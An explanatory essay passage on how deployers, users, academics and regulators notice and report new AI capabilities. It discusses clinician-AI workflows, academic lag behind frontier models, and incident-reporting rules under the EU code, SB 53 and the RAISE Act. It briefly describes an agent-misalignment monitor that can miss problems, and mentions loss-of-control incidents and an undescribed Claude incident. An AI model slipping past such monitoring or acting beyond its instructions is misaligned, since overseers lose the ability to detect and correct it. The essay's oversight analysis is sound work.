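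A hospital that tracked only its doctors' results would have concluded that GPT-4 added almost nothing. The model was capable of more, but the doctors had not been trained to prompt it and could ignore its suggestions when they disagreed.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a different way for clinicians to work with AI, using 70 participants. The clinician and a customised GPT system analysed the case independently. The system then set out where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on the differences. Clinicians scored 85% on average when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% with ordinary references.

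The two trials used written cases rather than real patients, and they differed in too many ways to compare their scores directly. But they suggest that a deployer who finds a model disappointing should try changing the workflow before concluding that the model isn't capable.

Developers give deployers some help, but little of it concerns new abilities. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for software developers, describes a system that checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when it does something consequential, such as deleting data. The system can stop a conversation, but OpenAI warns that it can also miss problems or flag legitimate activity. If an agent carried out its instructions in a surprisingly capable way, there would be no problem for such a monitor to flag.

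A deployer also has little reason to announce what it finds. A useful ability gives it an advantage as long as competitors don't know about it, and news of a harmful one might alarm its customers. The deployer may use the ability without reporting it, as clinicians may when they discover new uses for drugs.

### Users and bystanders

Ordinary users have the worst tools for noticing a new capability. They can't see a model's activations or compare copies saved during training, and they get a model only after its release. But they are also the least inhibited, since they try things no tester would be paid to try and lose nothing by posting a strange result. Most of the quick discoveries in the dated record came about this way.

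Someone may notice without using the model. DSEwiki's moderator only had to see that the site had suddenly become busy. An effect outside the company can be easier to spot than the same effect in its records, because people can compare it with what is normal there. Seventeen thousand posts would be a tiny share of OpenAI's transcripts, but on the wiki they were about 850 times the previous decade's traffic.

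Users can see a new ability without recognising it as one, which is the harder step. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes popular beliefs that are partly true but mislead people about what models can do. Two of them can lead a user to dismiss a surprising answer. A user who thinks models are "just autocomplete" can put the answer down to luck, and one who thinks they only repeat their training data can assume somebody else wrote it first. Both explanations are sometimes correct, so Lin suggests checking them, for example by asking whether the output matches a known text.

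The opposite mistake, treating the model as a humanlike mind, leads people to report abilities that aren't there. Lin's article is an argument and doesn't measure how often either mistake happens, but it does cite examples of the dismissive one in official documents. The publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, for instance, told authors that language models can't replicate human creative and critical thinking. An editor who accepts that claim may be slow to believe evidence against it.

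### Academics, often a few models behind

Academics test models more carefully than most users do, but they are often slow. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database for academic papers dated January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 met their criteria for studies that evaluate language models.

Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks and puts GPT-5 at 150. In the 12,668 papers whose models could be placed on this index, the models trailed the best public model at the time of the evaluation by a median of 10.45 points, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

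For scale, they note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Anthropic released them nine months apart, so a gap of 10.45 points represents very roughly a year of progress. That is the gap on the day of the test, and any wait for publication adds to it.

The headline figure may be too high. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of their evaluation, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about four months by the same rough conversion. But authors who record their dates may be more careful about choosing a current model, so the typical gap could lie anywhere between the two figures.

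Using an older model does little harm if readers know which one it was and how the researchers ran it. But in an estimated 52.5% of abstracts, researchers drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

Small handicaps also compound. If nine choices, such as the model, the prompt and the tools, each reduce performance by 10%, and the losses are independent, only 39% remains (0.9⁹). Gringras and Salahshoor point out that the losses aren't independent, and that they didn't rerun any of the studies. Nobody knows how many conclusions would change with a newer model or a better setup. Still, a paper reporting that "AI" can't do something may discourage people from trying it for years after AI becomes able to do it.

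Papers on older models can still help with retrospective testing, if they record the exact model and settings.

### What the law requires

Governments can run their own tests, and OpenAI has worked with institutes in the US and Britain. But governments depend heavily on companies to tell them what happens inside those companies. The lawmakers who wrote to Altman in October complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the employees' warnings in its earlier reply to them, on 31 August.

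Three sets of rules now require companies to tell governments more, or soon will. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI has signed it in full. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws aimed at the largest developers.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
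|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines under the AI Act possible from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Open-ended testing | Required, for severe ("systemic") risks | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | The company discovers the incident | The company determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
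| Staff who report | No retaliation for telling authorities about systemic risks | Protection for certain safety staff | No protection of its own, but general state labour law applies |

The Next Web disputed OpenAI's claim that there was no clear standard for reporting, because the code sets deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's position has some merit, because the deadlines apply to serious incidents, and a model that behaves oddly without causing serious harm may not count as one.

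California's SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, so it probably wouldn't protect an employee for talking to one. It does help with internal deployment, since large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models.

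All three deadlines begin when the company knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. They can shorten the time between when a company recognizes an incident and when the authorities learn of it, but not the time before anyone at the company notices. For the Claude incident that happened in January and surfaced in August, a 15-day limit would have started in August. Discovering a new ability usually doesn't trigger a deadline, because the rules define an incident mainly by harm or by a serious loss of control.

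The EU code comes closest to dealing with capabilities themselves. Signatories must update their risk report when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because its capabilities have changed materially. They must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties, so fixed benchmarks alone are not enough. But the testing has to serve the assessment of systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. If the code had existed in 2020, it would not have required OpenAI to find out whether GPT-3 could do better at arithmetic by writing out the steps.
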